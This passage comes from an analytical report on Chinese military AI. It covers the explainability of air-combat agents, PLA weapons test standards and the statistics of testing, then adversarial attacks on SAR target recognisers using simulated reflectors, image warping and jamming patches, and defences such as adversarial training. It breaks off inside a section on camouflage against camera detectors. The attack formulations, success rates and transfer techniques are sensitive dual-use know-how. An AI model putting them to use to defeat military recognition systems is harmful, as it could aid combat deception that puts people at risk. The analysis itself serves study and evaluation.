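The 2025 follow-up from Xi'an does test its explanations. Xiong and colleagues want the pilot of a crewed aircraft fighting alongside drones to understand what a drone's decision is based on. They use the Bayesian network to find the key moments in a flight, and Shapley values to work out how much each input (a piece of information about the fight) contributed at those moments. They then used these results to rebuild the set of inputs without losing performance, and checked the explanations by removing inputs in simulation. This is the right kind of experiment, but it would be weaker evidence if they retrained the network each time, because a new network's success shows less about how the old one decided.

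Other recent work shows only that its explanations are plausible. *Interpreting Decision-Making Behavior in AI-Piloted Aircraft in Aerial Combat Scenarios* (2025) comes from Southeast University and the National Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering, both in Nanjing, and the laboratory paid for it. The researchers trained combat programs against each other in a simulator without missiles, where an aircraft wins by holding a good firing position within a kilometre of its opponent. They cut five-second pieces out of the fights and used an expert system, a program of fixed rules, to label each piece with a sentence about what the aircraft was doing and why. They then trained a separate language model to produce those sentences from the flight data. Its sentences matched the labels exactly 96.84% of the time on the test set.

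That figure measures agreement with the expert system. The language model receives the flight paths of the two aircraft but no information about the network that chose the manoeuvres, so it would produce the same "explanation" for a human pilot who flew the same path. The paper nonetheless presents these sentences as a way to gain pilots' trust quickly.

In *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a team made up mostly of CETC staff, tested a trained network and a more readable decision tree against the same expert-written strategy. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions, and theirs draws on 16 facts about the fight, such as whether the enemy missile has switched on its radar. The network won 88 fights, drew 8 and lost 4, while the tree won 86, drew 5 and lost 9. The extra losses could be due to chance in samples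 of this size. If the tree itself flies the aircraft, its explanation is faithful because the questions determine what the aircraft does. If the tree is only used to explain the network's decisions, it is an imitation that may differ from the network in the unusual cases where a pilot needs help.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *基于显式对手建模的一对一超视距空战策略认知*, also use explanation methods to model an opponent's strategy in air combat beyond visual range. For each decision point, they estimate how likely the opponent is to take each action and how a few key variables affect that likelihood. In simulated fights, their model explained the opponent's actions and exposed its weaknesses more fully than existing methods did. They propose using the results to improve tactics and guide equipment development.

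## Testing and certifying intelligent weapons

A military needs trials to learn how often a system will fail, because an explanation of one decision doesn't show this. The PLA's basic rules for trials took effect on 10 February 2022 and have 56 articles in 11 chapters, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022). Grevatt (2022), of the defence publisher Janes, gives their English title as "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment".

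Zhou Chenming, a researcher at the Yuan Wang think tank in Beijing, told Chan in *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules* that the main purpose of the rules was to give the PLA the final decision, because it is the customer. This matters for AI because a firm that trains a model could otherwise also choose the test images, and would be tempted to choose easy ones. The PLA had been working toward this for some years. In an interview on the PLA's news site, 81.cn (2019), Wang Changqin described efforts since 2012 to build a test system that ensures equipment suits real combat, and to hold people responsible for the rest of their lives for the equipment's quality.

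### Stages and standards

Chinese specialists generally distinguish three stages of testing, though Xinhua's notice doesn't name them. One is the performance trial (性能试验), which checks whether the equipment meets its technical specification, for instance whether a drone's camera can detect a truck at five kilometres.

Operational trials (作战试验) come next. Wang Zhi, of PLA Unit 91776, defines them in *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* (2019) as trials in near-combat surroundings and against opposition, which show whether equipment is effective and suitable for its mission. Wang was writing about electronic warfare, where a jammer's value depends on how enemy radar operators respond. A target recogniser's value similarly depends on the enemy, who can hide or disguise the targets.

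In-service assessment (在役考核) continues in ordinary units after fielding. This may be the first time an AI system receives inputs that no test team selected.

Military representatives inspect the equipment that the PLA orders or sends for repair. The current standard for these inspections, GJB 3677B (2023), is general. Factory inspection is good at finding faults that differ from one item to the next, like a badly machined barrel. But every copy of a trained model has the same weights, so if one copy confuses trucks with launchers, they all will, and inspecting more copies won't help find the error.

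Other military standards regulate how people work more than what a model can do. The PLA General Armament Department's *Quality management requirements of large scale test* (2004), issued long before the current generation of AI weapons, covers how to plan big weapons trials, analyse the results and correct faults. GJB 5000B, a newer standard, rates how well a firm develops, tests and maintains military software, though a firm could follow the process perfectly and still train a recogniser on poor images. In their article on software support, Chen, Chen and colleagues report that thousands of defence firms have passed it, and credit it with cutting defects by 20% and development time by 30%.

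China has also revised its regulation on developing military equipment. The new version, in force since 1 March 2025, has 49 articles and covers quality control, acceptance procedures and safety, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025).

The most detailed public standard for testing unmanned systems is *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025). It comes from a learned society, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), and isn't a military standard. Sixteen organisations drafted it, including the China Flight Test Establishment, the Beijing Institute of Technology and an agricultural company, but no PLA unit. Its military purpose is still clear, because the tests cover threat assessment, electronic jamming and the recognition of enemy intentions.

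Testing under this standard has three steps, with a review after each. Testers first run the whole system in simulation. They then connect real hardware, such as a flight computer, to the simulator, which feeds it artificial sensor data. Finally, they test real vehicles on a range at least two kilometres square, with woods, hills, water and a mock town. The tests must cover groups of 2 to 8, 9 to 20 and more than 20 vehicles; communication delays from 50 milliseconds to two seconds; loss of satellite navigation; and the failure of individual vehicles.

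CICC sets limits for the measuring equipment (for example, no more than 1% of the data may go missing) but no minimum rate for recognising targets. The instructions for calculating that rate also appear to contain a drafting error. In the table, testers enter the number of targets present where the number correctly recognised should go, and the number of missions completed where the number of targets present should go, so following it literally would produce a meaningless figure.

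In November 2025 the society followed this with *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems*. The PLA may have its own standards for AI weapons that it doesn't publish.

### Too many scenarios and too few trials

The notes to the testing section of Bresnick's study cite five articles for problems with testing and seven more for its importance or ways to improve it. Bresnick explains the difference by noting that testing military AI had only recently become a subject of interest, so authors had more to say about building a system of tests than about faults in the existing one.

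Two of the authors, Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, argue that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that ten features of a battlefield can vary, such as the weather, the light, the terrain and the amount of jamming, and that each has five settings. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

Testing every combination of the ten features would take almost 27,000 years at one live trial a day. A simulator that ran one trial a second would need 113 days, which is practical. But ten features are few for a battlefield, and adding five more would increase the simulation time to about 970 years.

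Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to test. One common method tests every pair of settings together at least once, which takes only a few dozen well-chosen trials in this example. This would catch a recogniser that fails in fog at night, but it could easily miss one that fails only when fog, darkness and a camouflage net coincide.

The minimum in the CICC standard is weaker still. It requires three of the nine possible combinations of weather and light: a clear day, rain at dusk and fog at night. Because fog is tested only at night, a tester who used just these three couldn't tell whether fog or darkness had caused a failure.

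A second calculation concerns how much a run of successes proves. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. With one failure in the 300, it could be as high as about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

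Even these figures hold only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. A weapon that succeeds 300 times against clean vehicles in an open field could still fail often against muddy vehicles in a wood. Three hundred live trials is also a lot to run. Some writers in Bresnick's study complain about the cost of testing, and Niu and Wang add that the tests can be dangerous. Testing whether an armed drone obeys an abort command, for instance, puts people at risk if the drone doesn't obey.

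A lack of standards makes test results harder to combine or compare. If one supplier counts half-hidden vehicles in its recognition rate and another leaves them out, a buyer can't compare the two figures. Xu Chenhua wrote in 2020 that intelligent weapons were still at an early stage of standardization. That year Guo Yongjin and Ju Hongbin, who study unmanned equipment at sea, complained that development was taking place in "scattered and chaotic conditions", in Bresnick's translation.

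### Measuring intelligence and testing swarms

A more basic difficulty, according to Xue Ying and Fang Chao, is that testers have no agreed way to measure how intelligent a system is. They think this undermines trust in the system. Bresnick cites only their article for this point, so the complaint may not be widespread.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with composite scores. *Combination weighting based cloud model evaluation of autonomous capability of ground-attack UAV* grades attack drones on five aspects: detection, planning and decision-making, carrying out the attack, safety management, and learning. Each aspect's weight depends partly on structured judgements of its importance and partly on the data. In simulation, the method assigned three types of drone to different levels of autonomy.

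Any such score can hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, a drone that gets 90 out of 100 on four aspects and 40 on safety averages 80, the same as a drone that gets 80 on all five. Calculating the weights from the data can make this worse. The usual method gives more weight to aspects on which the candidates differ, so safety would count for little if all of them were equally unsafe. Separate minimum scores for each aspect would be more useful than a total for deciding whether to field a weapon.

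Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, are harder to test than single vehicles. In *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2020), a team mainly from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University argues that swarms go far beyond what traditional testing was designed for. One reason is emergence (涌现), behaviour that arises when the members interact but that none of them shows alone. A drone that always gives way to its neighbours will pass every individual test, but fifty of them might block each other in a narrow valley.

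A swarm's reliability can't be calculated just by multiplying the reliability of its individual drones. If each of 20 drones works 99% of the time and their failures are independent, all 20 will work 82% of the time. But drones that run the same model tend to make the same mistake at the same moment. All 20 will therefore work on more than 82% of missions, but on some missions the whole swarm will be lost at once.

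Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang want everyone involved, from device makers and network suppliers to end users, to test their own part rigorously before anyone connects the parts. Bresnick concludes from the articles that the PLA would need to test a drone alone and then as part of its swarm.

*Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists Chinese flights of 67, 119 and 200 fixed-wing drones in 2016 and 2017, and an exercise with 56 unmanned boats in 2018. It gives the number of craft and the manoeuvres for each, but no failure rates. Zhao and colleagues find that the evaluation of swarms suffers from unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. One of the seven common methods they review uses a neural network to evaluate the swarm, and that network would also need testing. The 2025 CICC standard sets some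 of the procedure, but its largest category starts at 21 vehicles, and a successful test at that size is little evidence of how a swarm of 200 would perform.

### The proposed remedies

Simulation is the most popular remedy. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (2024), Zhong, Zhang and Wu of PLA Unit 63966 build digital models of a piece of equipment and the surrounding terrain, then repeatedly compare the models with trials and correct them. In their example, digital testing was quicker and cheaper than testing the real equipment. In *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues go further by proposing to link simulated and real battlefields throughout a system's life, with opposing teams fighting in both.

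A simulation can show that a system fails, but the system's successes are only as informative as the simulation is accurate. If the programmers left out how wet leaves reflect radar, a million simulated trials won't reveal that wet leaves cause recognition errors. Chen and colleagues favour digital twins because live tests are limited by space, cost and safety, and miss extreme conditions, so some software defects appear only in combat. But they report that most PLA equipment has no complete twin. They describe a warship whose digital model reproduces the hardware but not the logic of the fire-control software, the part an AI tester would most need.

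Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou recommend standard datasets for testing missiles that use AI. These would make suppliers' results comparable and tests easy to repeat. But models have scored high on MSTAR, which is also a standard dataset, while relying heavily on the background. A secret test set would stop suppliers from tuning their models to the answers, but models could still rely on the background if the test images came from the same few sites as the training images.

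Several authors ask for dedicated test facilities for unmanned equipment. A test range provides real weather, radio interference and mechanical faults, and testers know exactly where every target is. But its terrain is fixed and its stock of targets is limited, so a model that developers adjust after each visit may gradually adapt to that range. Chinese crews also play the enemy, and they can only guess at what a foreign force would do.

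Civilian researchers have similar trouble. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, review work on keeping AI running through faults and attacks in systems like power grids, self-driving cars and hospitals. They find that most evaluations use measures suited to a laboratory, such as accuracy or the success rate of attacks, and lack realistic scenarios. Sudden component failures and hacking are hard to reproduce systematically. They call for shared test platforms that combine several kinds of disruption. Their review suggests that the PLA is less likely to be able to borrow a finished method from civilian industry, though it isn't evidence about the PLA's own test ranges.

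Formal verification, the field of the early trustworthy AI advocate He Jifeng, isn't among the testing remedies in Bresnick's study. It replaces trials with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a defined set. For example, the earlier linear classifier has 10,000 pixels and weights of average size 0.05, so if no pixel changes by more than 0.01, the score can't move by more than 5. An image that scores 6 for "tank" will therefore keep its label under every such change, including changes nobody has thought of, while an image that scores 2 has no such guarantee.

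A verification program can calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each unit in a deep network could take. These ranges tend to widen with each layer and may become too wide to prove anything. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can double with each additional unit.

The proof also covers only properties that an engineer can write as mathematics. An engineer can easily specify that no pixel changes by more than 0.01, but not that a vehicle is a tank, however muddy, because nobody has a formula for what a tank looks like. Li, Xu and colleagues judge that research on making AI reasoning transparent and verifiable is still at an early stage. The ordinary code around a weapon's AI model is probably easier to verify. Engineers might prove, for example, that the program never releases a bomb when the navigation system places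 the drone outside a permitted area. That guarantee would hold whatever the model's output, but it would not protect against an enemy falsifying the drone's position.

Weapons need retesting after their software is updated. Chen and colleagues point out that software, unlike hardware, doesn't wear out, so it becomes more reliable as programmers fix its defects, provided that the fixes don't introduce new ones. Trained models don't fit this pattern well, because retraining on new images can change all the weights at once, and the model may lose abilities it had before. Strictly speaking, testers must then restart their count of failure-free trials from zero.

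Frequent updates are nevertheless attractive in war. Chen and colleagues give the example of Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone. They say its recognition rate for armoured vehicles rose from 65% to 89% by 2025 as its developers learned from battlefield data. If the PLA updated a model every month and ran 300 live trials each time, that model would need 3,600 trials a year. Testers could more easily rerun a fixed set of old tests after each update, which would show whether the model had lost a known ability but not whether it had acquired a new fault. Even that is impossible for a weapon that keeps learning during a mission, because the model will have changed between approval and attack.

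## Attacks on radar target recognition

An enemy looks for the conditions in which a recogniser does worst, rather than the normal conditions that testers try to represent. Chinese researchers have studied how well this works against software that recognises vehicles and ships in SAR images. They began with methods developed for photographs, such as FGSM and PGD, which suit radar poorly.

Those methods edit a stored image. To use them in war, an attacker would have to break into the computer that holds the enemy's radar images, and an intruder with that much access could probably change the label instead. An army that wants to hide a tank normally controls only the tank, the ground around it and its own transmitters. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) assumes an attacker in this position, who can disturb the image only by placing objects near the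 ground vehicle they want to protect.

Such an attacker can't change pixels one at a time, because the radar's computer combines echoes from the whole flight path. Even a tiny reflector appears as a bright centre with fainter side lobes that spill into neighbouring pixels, and anything the attacker adds to the scene shows up as a combination of these patterns. A PGD change instead raises one pixel by a few grey levels, lowers the next, and so on across the image. Reproducing it would take a separately tuned echo for almost every pixel, including some that cancel the natural echo of bare ground, and no ordinary object produces such echoes.

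Radar software often filters out speckle and rescales the brightness before the recogniser receives the image, and either step can erase an attack that changes pixels by only a few grey levels.

### From pixels to reflectors

The 2021 review by Sun and colleagues was published before most researchers took this problem seriously. Four of its five authors are at NUDT, and the second author, Chen Jin, works at the Beijing Institute of Remote Sensing Information. The review lists 32 attacks and 60 defences. It classes 42 of the defences as "active", because they harden the model or clean up its input, and 18 as "passive", because they are mostly meant to detect altered images. Nearly all of these methods come from research on photographs.

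The review's worked example, on radar images of ships, also changes stored pixels. Besides the FGSM and PGD results, it includes HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that works by querying the model, under which accuracy was 63%. An attacker could not query an enemy's radar station this way. Some of the changes were also large. Images altered by FGSM averaged about 0.08 on an index of structural similarity where identical images score 1. Another white-box attack, DeepFool, kept the average at about 0.90 and still cut accuracy to 29%.

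A year later, in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced unrestricted pixel changes with simulated reflectors. All five researchers work at NUDT, so this is PLA research. They present the method as a way to make recognisers more robust.

Their method uses a standard approximation from radar physics. At high frequencies, the echo of a complicated object is close to the sum of the echoes from a limited number of points and edges, called scattering centres. (These are the bright dots that make up a tank in a SAR image.) Seven numbers describe each centre: its strength, its position in two directions, its length and orientation, and how its echo varies with radar frequency and viewing direction. From these numbers a program calculates the echo, and from the echo the patch of image that the radar would produce. If p₁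 to p_N are the descriptions of N added reflectors and I is the resulting image, the altered picture is

x' = x + I(p₁, …, p_N).

The attack searches for the reflector descriptions that raise the recogniser's loss the most. With three reflectors, it adjusts 21 numbers, while a pixel attack on the 88-by-88 image used by the smallest recogniser in the study adjusts 7,744. The reflector attack therefore gives the attacker much less freedom, but each change it makes has the form of a radar echo.

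Peng and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model's weights, the radar's settings and the exact direction from which the radar views the target. They attacked eight networks with 1,000 MSTAR test images that all eight had classified correctly, and calculated new reflectors for each image. One reflector fooled the networks in 53.7% of cases on average, two in 77.1% and three in 87.2%. A single reflector was least effective against MobileNetV2 (39.5%) and most effective against AlexNet (67.3%).

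They also compared the method with pixel attacks. The table shows average success rates over the eight networks when the attacker knows the weights. The second column of figures shows the success rate after applying a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The last column shows how often images made for one network also fooled another.

| Attack | Weights known | After a median filter | On another network |
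| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three simulated reflectors | 87.2% | 62.7% | 25.7% |
| PGD, small changes to all pixels | 53.8% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| PGD, changes to a few pixels | 80.4% | 0.2% | 44.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner, smallest possible changes | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Speckle-variant attack | 85.6% | 77.0% | 38.3% |

The Carlini and Wagner attack ranked first on stored images, where it almost always succeeded, but one routine filter made it nearly harmless.

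However, the speckle-variant attack, an earlier method from the same group, survived filtering better than the reflector method and carried over to other networks more often. It changes pixels in patches around the target, and these changes need not match echoes that an object could produce. The argument for the reflector method therefore depends on how realistic its reflectors are.

That realism is open to doubt. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2026), in *SAIPAS*, object that the method may put reflectors in the vehicle's radar shadow, where a real object would return nothing because the pulse doesn't reach it. The formula x + I is also a problem because the recogniser receives only the brightness of the image, and brightnesses don't simply add, since two echoes in one pixel can reinforce or cancel each other. Peng and colleagues justify adding the images by noting that image formation is linear,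 but that is true only while the computer is still combining waves. Some of the calculated images may therefore differ from what real reflectors would produce. Peng and colleagues did the whole study on a computer and left real-world validation to future work.

### Unseen models and unseen data

An army without the weights of the enemy's recognition model can train its own model, called a surrogate, and compute an attack on that. The attack may also work on the enemy's model, because networks trained for the same task often learn to rely on similar features.

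In the 2022 study, three reflectors calculated using one network fooled another in 25.7% of cases on average. In Peng and colleagues' transfer tests, VGG11 was the most useful surrogate, and attacks calculated using it succeeded against the other seven networks 33.0% of the time. Even these figures overstate what an attacker could achieve in a war, because all eight networks were trained on the same MSTAR images, while the two sides would have trained theirs on different ones.

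Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) took up this weakness in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*. The lead author is the same, and all six authors are at NUDT, one at its test centre in Xi'an. They argue that experiments with shared data can be "insignificant or misleading" if the enemy guards both the model and the images. In their view, a more realistic attacker simulates radar images of its own vehicles, since it knows their shape and can work out the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing geometry from intelligence and the signals it receives.

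The test used SAMPLE, a US Air Force Research Laboratory data set that pairs 1,345 measured radar images of ten vehicles with simulated versions. The vehicles include the American M1 and M60 tanks and Soviet designs. Eleven target networks were trained on the measured images. Attacks built with a surrogate network trained on the same images fooled the targets up to 79.5% of the time on average. When the surrogate was trained only on the simulated images, the best of the six attacks reached 42.5%, and plain PGD fell from 51.9% to 25.0%.

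Peng and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap. They added random noise to the simulated images and retrained the surrogate so that the noise hardly changed the direction of the attack. A direction that hardly changes with noise is also more likely to stay the same between simulated and real images. They report that this significantly improved several attacks without access to the enemy's model or data.

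All the rates in that comparison come from pixel attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels out of 255. They measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker works from simulations, but not how often reflectors would succeed. This study also took place entirely on a computer.

### Viewing angles

A reflector fixed in place can't be adjusted for each new image. A corner reflector, made of three plates at right angles, returns a strong echo only over a limited range of directions, and the vehicle itself looks different from each direction. An attack calculated for one direction may have no effect when the aircraft comes from another.

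Lemeire and colleagues looked for a single arrangement that works from many directions. They are at Adelaide University in Australia, and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for the work, so it is no evidence of what the PLA is doing. It is a useful check on the NUDT method, though, because it models the reflectors more carefully. For N viewing directions, the program searches for the arrangement r that maximises

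(1/N) × the sum of the losses on xₙ + Rₙ(r),

where xₙ is the vehicle's image from direction n and Rₙ(r) is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same direction. An arrangement that works perfectly from one side and fails from the others therefore scores badly.

The attacker in this study still knew the radar's specifications and, in the main test, the model's weights. On MSTAR, four simulated reflectors fooled the radar recogniser AConvNet in 69.1% of cases. When the attacker knew the exact angle and had to attack only one image, a single reflector succeeded in up to 99.2% of cases. This second case matches the assumption behind the NUDT results.

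Random arrangements with the same coverage of directions succeeded only 7.4% of the time. The calculated pattern matters much more than the presence of extra bright spots, and an army that got the pattern slightly wrong might benefit little.

The arrangements transferred unevenly between networks. Those calculated on AConvNet fooled AlexNet in 76.9% of cases, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself, but those calculated on other networks were generally less effective when used against a different network. MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool, whichever network the arrangements were calculated on.

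Lemeire and colleagues note that their simulation ignores pulses that bounce between the hull and the reflectors, and parts of the vehicle that block the radar's view of a reflector. It also assumes that the reflectors are in exact positions, where they might obstruct a hatch or a sight on a real vehicle. If the vehicle moved relative to its surroundings, the crew would have to realign the reflectors. The researchers found no validated flight test of any attack of this kind in the literature.

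### Warping and jamming

Two 2026 papers are from Fudan University, a civilian university in Shanghai, and list no military co-authors. They show where Chinese research in this field is heading but are weaker evidence about the PLA than the NUDT papers.

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps the image instead of adding anything to it. It divides the image into a grid of nine cells with a control point in each, moves the points slightly, and stretches the image smoothly between them. The central point, on the vehicle, may move less than the eight around it. The attack exploits recognisers' reliance on the ground around the vehicle, which Li and colleagues found in their audit.

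Warping fooled eight networks on an average of 78.6% of MSTAR test images when the attacker knew the networks' weights, compared with 73.0% for PGD. The test was easy for the recognisers because Zhang and colleagues split the images into training and test sets at random, not by viewing angle. They give no success rates for networks whose weights the attacker doesn't know. They describe the warped images as hard to notice, but similarity to the originals averaged only 0.57 on a scale where identical images score 1. This was still the highest average among the nine attacks they compared.

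An attacker cannot warp the ground itself to match the altered image. SAR places each echo in the image according to its travel time and its frequency shift as the radar flies past, so moving a bush three pixels to the left means changing both for that bush alone. Zhang and colleagues accept that doing this physically "remains challenging" and suggest that deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends the radar false echoes, might offer a way.

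*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) takes jamming as its starting point. The target is a detector, a program that finds ships in a larger scene and draws a box around each. The attack subtracts a calculated pattern from the part of the image that contains the ship, which dims parts of the ship. The attacker knows the detector's weights and uses the correct labels to position and size the pattern.

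On 100 images from the public SAR-Ship-Dataset, the attack raised the share of ships the detector missed from 4% to 41%. False alarms rose from one in about 23 images to one per image. The detector's average precision, which combines both kinds of error, fell from 97.9 to 37.2 out of 100, while the best of three older patch attacks lowered it to 64.0. Zhang and colleagues also tried the altered images on five other detectors and describe the transfer as effective. All five are versions of YOLO, the same family as the original detector, so the test gives little evidence of how well the attack would work on an unrelated design.

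The paper calls the attack "physically realizable", but tests it only on stored images and merely outlines how a jammer might carry it out. In the outline, the jamming signal is added to the ship's echoes before the radar forms its image. To make the ship dimmer, the signal would have to partly cancel those echoes, which requires precise timing. If the two signals are equally strong, an error of more than a sixth of a wavelength brightens the ship instead. At the MSTAR radar's wavelength of about three centimetres, that limit is about five millimetres over a signal path of kilometres. A jammer on a rolling ship would have to stay within it while a satellite or aircraft passes at a distance that can only be estimated. Ordinary noise jamming is far less demanding, but it reveals to the enemy that jamming is taking place.

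### Adversarial training as a defence

The most direct defence is to train the recogniser on attacks. Adversarial training looks for weights w that keep the average loss small even after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over d of L(w, x + d, y) ], with d inside the limit.

Here L is the loss, x an image, y its correct label and d the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change that most increases the loss, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the program uses the current weights to attack each batch of images, trains on the altered images, and repeats, so each new attack is computed against the updated model.

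The linear classifier from the background section shows how adversarial training changes a model. The worst-case shift in its score, which was 5, equals 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights, so the training pushes the weights down. If their average size fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the shift would fall to 1. But the model would then lose many faint clues that each helped a little on ordinary images, which is one reason robust models often make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them.

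Peng and colleagues tried the defence on AConvNet in their 2022 paper. They trained one version on simulated reflectors and another on PGD changes of up to 4 grey levels. The table shows the accuracy of each.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on reflectors | Trained on PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One reflector | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two reflectors | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
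| Three reflectors | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on reflectors recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to one reflector, but only about 42% of the accuracy lost to three. With three, the hardened model was still wrong more than half the time. Its wrong answers also had an average confidence of 81%, so an operator couldn't have screened them out by rejecting low-confidence results.

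The drop in accuracy on unaltered images, from 98.1% to 97.4%, looks small. It amounts to about 17 extra errors in the 2,425 images of the standard test. But MSTAR's test images closely resemble its training images, and the drop could be larger on unfamiliar terrain, where a recogniser needs as much information as possible.

The bottom row of the table is more worrying for anyone who has to approve a recogniser, because a supplier could truthfully report that a model had undergone adversarial training and still leave the buyer exposed to the attack the enemy uses. Training on reflectors cut the model's accuracy against PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%, and training on PGD gave almost no protection against reflectors. Peng and colleagues don't report a version trained on both.

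Adversarial training with PGD also protects less well against warping than against PGD itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet this way, the success rate of PGD attacks fell from 79% to 48%, while that of warping attacks fell only from 82% to 63%.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computing, because the program must compute an attack for every training image. Peng and colleagues reduced the computation by using a weaker attack in training, with one starting guess and 20 steps, than in testing, with 100 starting guesses and up to 90 steps. A more thorough attack in training might have given better protection. According to *ARMOR* (2026), hardened models also often need wider or deeper networks to balance accuracy and robustness well, which makes them slower in use. This is a drawback on a drone or missile, where space and power are limited.

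A newer American defence does not change the recogniser. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model to redraw the vehicle as it would look from other directions, classifies each view, and takes a vote over the results. The redrawing is meant to keep the vehicle recognisable while removing the attacker's pattern. The University of Arizona team tested the defence on 500 MSTAR images with the NUDT reflector attack. One reflector cut an undefended recogniser's accuracy from 90.0% to 53.9%, and a vote over ten generated views raised accuracy to 91.6%.

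The experiment also shows that the NUDT attack works when an unrelated group uses it, though less strongly. Three reflectors reduced the Arizona recogniser's accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 8.1% for AConvNet at NUDT. An attacker who knows about the view generator and includes it in the calculation would be a harder test of the defence. BPDA, one of the attacks in the review by Sun and colleagues, came from 2018 research on breaking defences that looked strong only because they hid the loss gradient from the attacker.

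### The distance to a working countermeasure

The published success rates each leave out part of the problem that an army in the field would face. Three reflectors fooled an unseen network in 25.7% of cases when both sides had trained on the same images and the attacker knew the viewing angle. In the SAMPLE experiments, working from simulated data cut the best rate by nearly half. In the Adelaide study, not knowing the angle reduced the rate by about 30%. If both losses applied in full to the reflector attack, the result would be

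25.7% × 0.53 × 0.70 ≈ 10%.

This is a rough guide, because the three figures come from different attacks and data sets, and a better surrogate or more reflectors would raise the result. It also leaves out the errors of real reflectors on real vehicles, and nobody has published measurements of those errors.

The vehicle studies also define success generously. They count an attack as successful if the recogniser gives any wrong label, even if it calls a T-72 a T-62 and the enemy still sees a tank. Peng and colleagues found that each type of vehicle tends to be mistaken for the same two to five others. With several attacks, the D7 bulldozer was often labelled a truck, an anti-aircraft gun or a T-62 tank, and an engineer unit would not want its bulldozer mistaken for a tank. A useful countermeasure would have to steer the recogniser towards a harmless label, which is harder than causing any error.

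The army using it would also get no feedback. A soldier can step back and check whether a camouflage net hides a truck from the eye, but the enemy doesn't reveal what its software made of an image. A software update could make the whole arrangement useless overnight without the army noticing. The enemy can also fly past again from another direction, or compare the radar image with a photograph. (Deceiving cameras is a separate line of research with its own physical tests.)

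The PLA could be further along than its publications suggest. It has its own radars, aircraft and vehicles, so it could run the missing flight tests privately, and it would probably keep successful results secret. In 2022, NUDT researchers named real-world validation as their next step. The absence of published trials is therefore only weak evidence that none took place. The open literature does show that the unsolved problems are large, above all getting attacks to transfer to an enemy's unknown model, and that a secret programme would need good intelligence about that model as well as good engineering.

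The same methods are much closer to practical use for testing one's own equipment. A PLA team evaluating a Chinese recogniser can have its weights, its training images and the radar's exact settings, so the white-box results apply directly. The team could run the reflector attack on every new model and reject those that a single simulated reflector fools. AConvNet, which has 98.1% accuracy on the standard MSTAR test, would have failed. Passing would prove little, because protection against one attack carried over badly to another.

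## Camouflage and deception against enemy AI

Software that interprets camera images is in one way easier to fool than software that interprets radar. Dark paint on a truck becomes dark pixels in a photograph, whereas a radar attacker has to produce echoes that combine correctly over an aircraft's whole flight path. Researchers can therefore test camera attacks on real objects fairly easily, by photographing one of their own army's trucks and running the picture through a recogniser. NUDT's published radar attacks had not reached the stage of testing on real objects.

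*FCA* (Full-coverage Camouflage Attack; Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) computes a pattern for the whole body of a car except the glass, tyres and lights. Earlier attacks often put a patch on one surface, such as the bonnet or a door, which is useless once the camera moves to the other side. Seven of the eight authors were at the Defense Innovation Institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, and the eighth was at Zhejiang University. They chose a car because traffic surveillance is so common, but nothing in the method is specific to cars.

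### A pattern computed over many views

The software under attack is a detector, which gives each object it finds a label and a confidence score. Write T for the pattern on the car and v for a view, meaning a camera position and a background. R(T, v) is the picture that the camera would take, and S is the detector's score for the car in that picture. The program looks for the pattern that minimises

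[ average over v of S(R(T, v)) ] + k × roughness.

Roughness measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and k sets how much weight it gets.

The views came from 12,500 images made with a driving simulator. In each round, the program draws the car with the current pattern, places it in a simulated scene and runs the detector. It then works backwards from the detector's score to find which way to change each part of the pattern. This is much like the PGD attack, except that the program adjusts one pattern for all the images at once.

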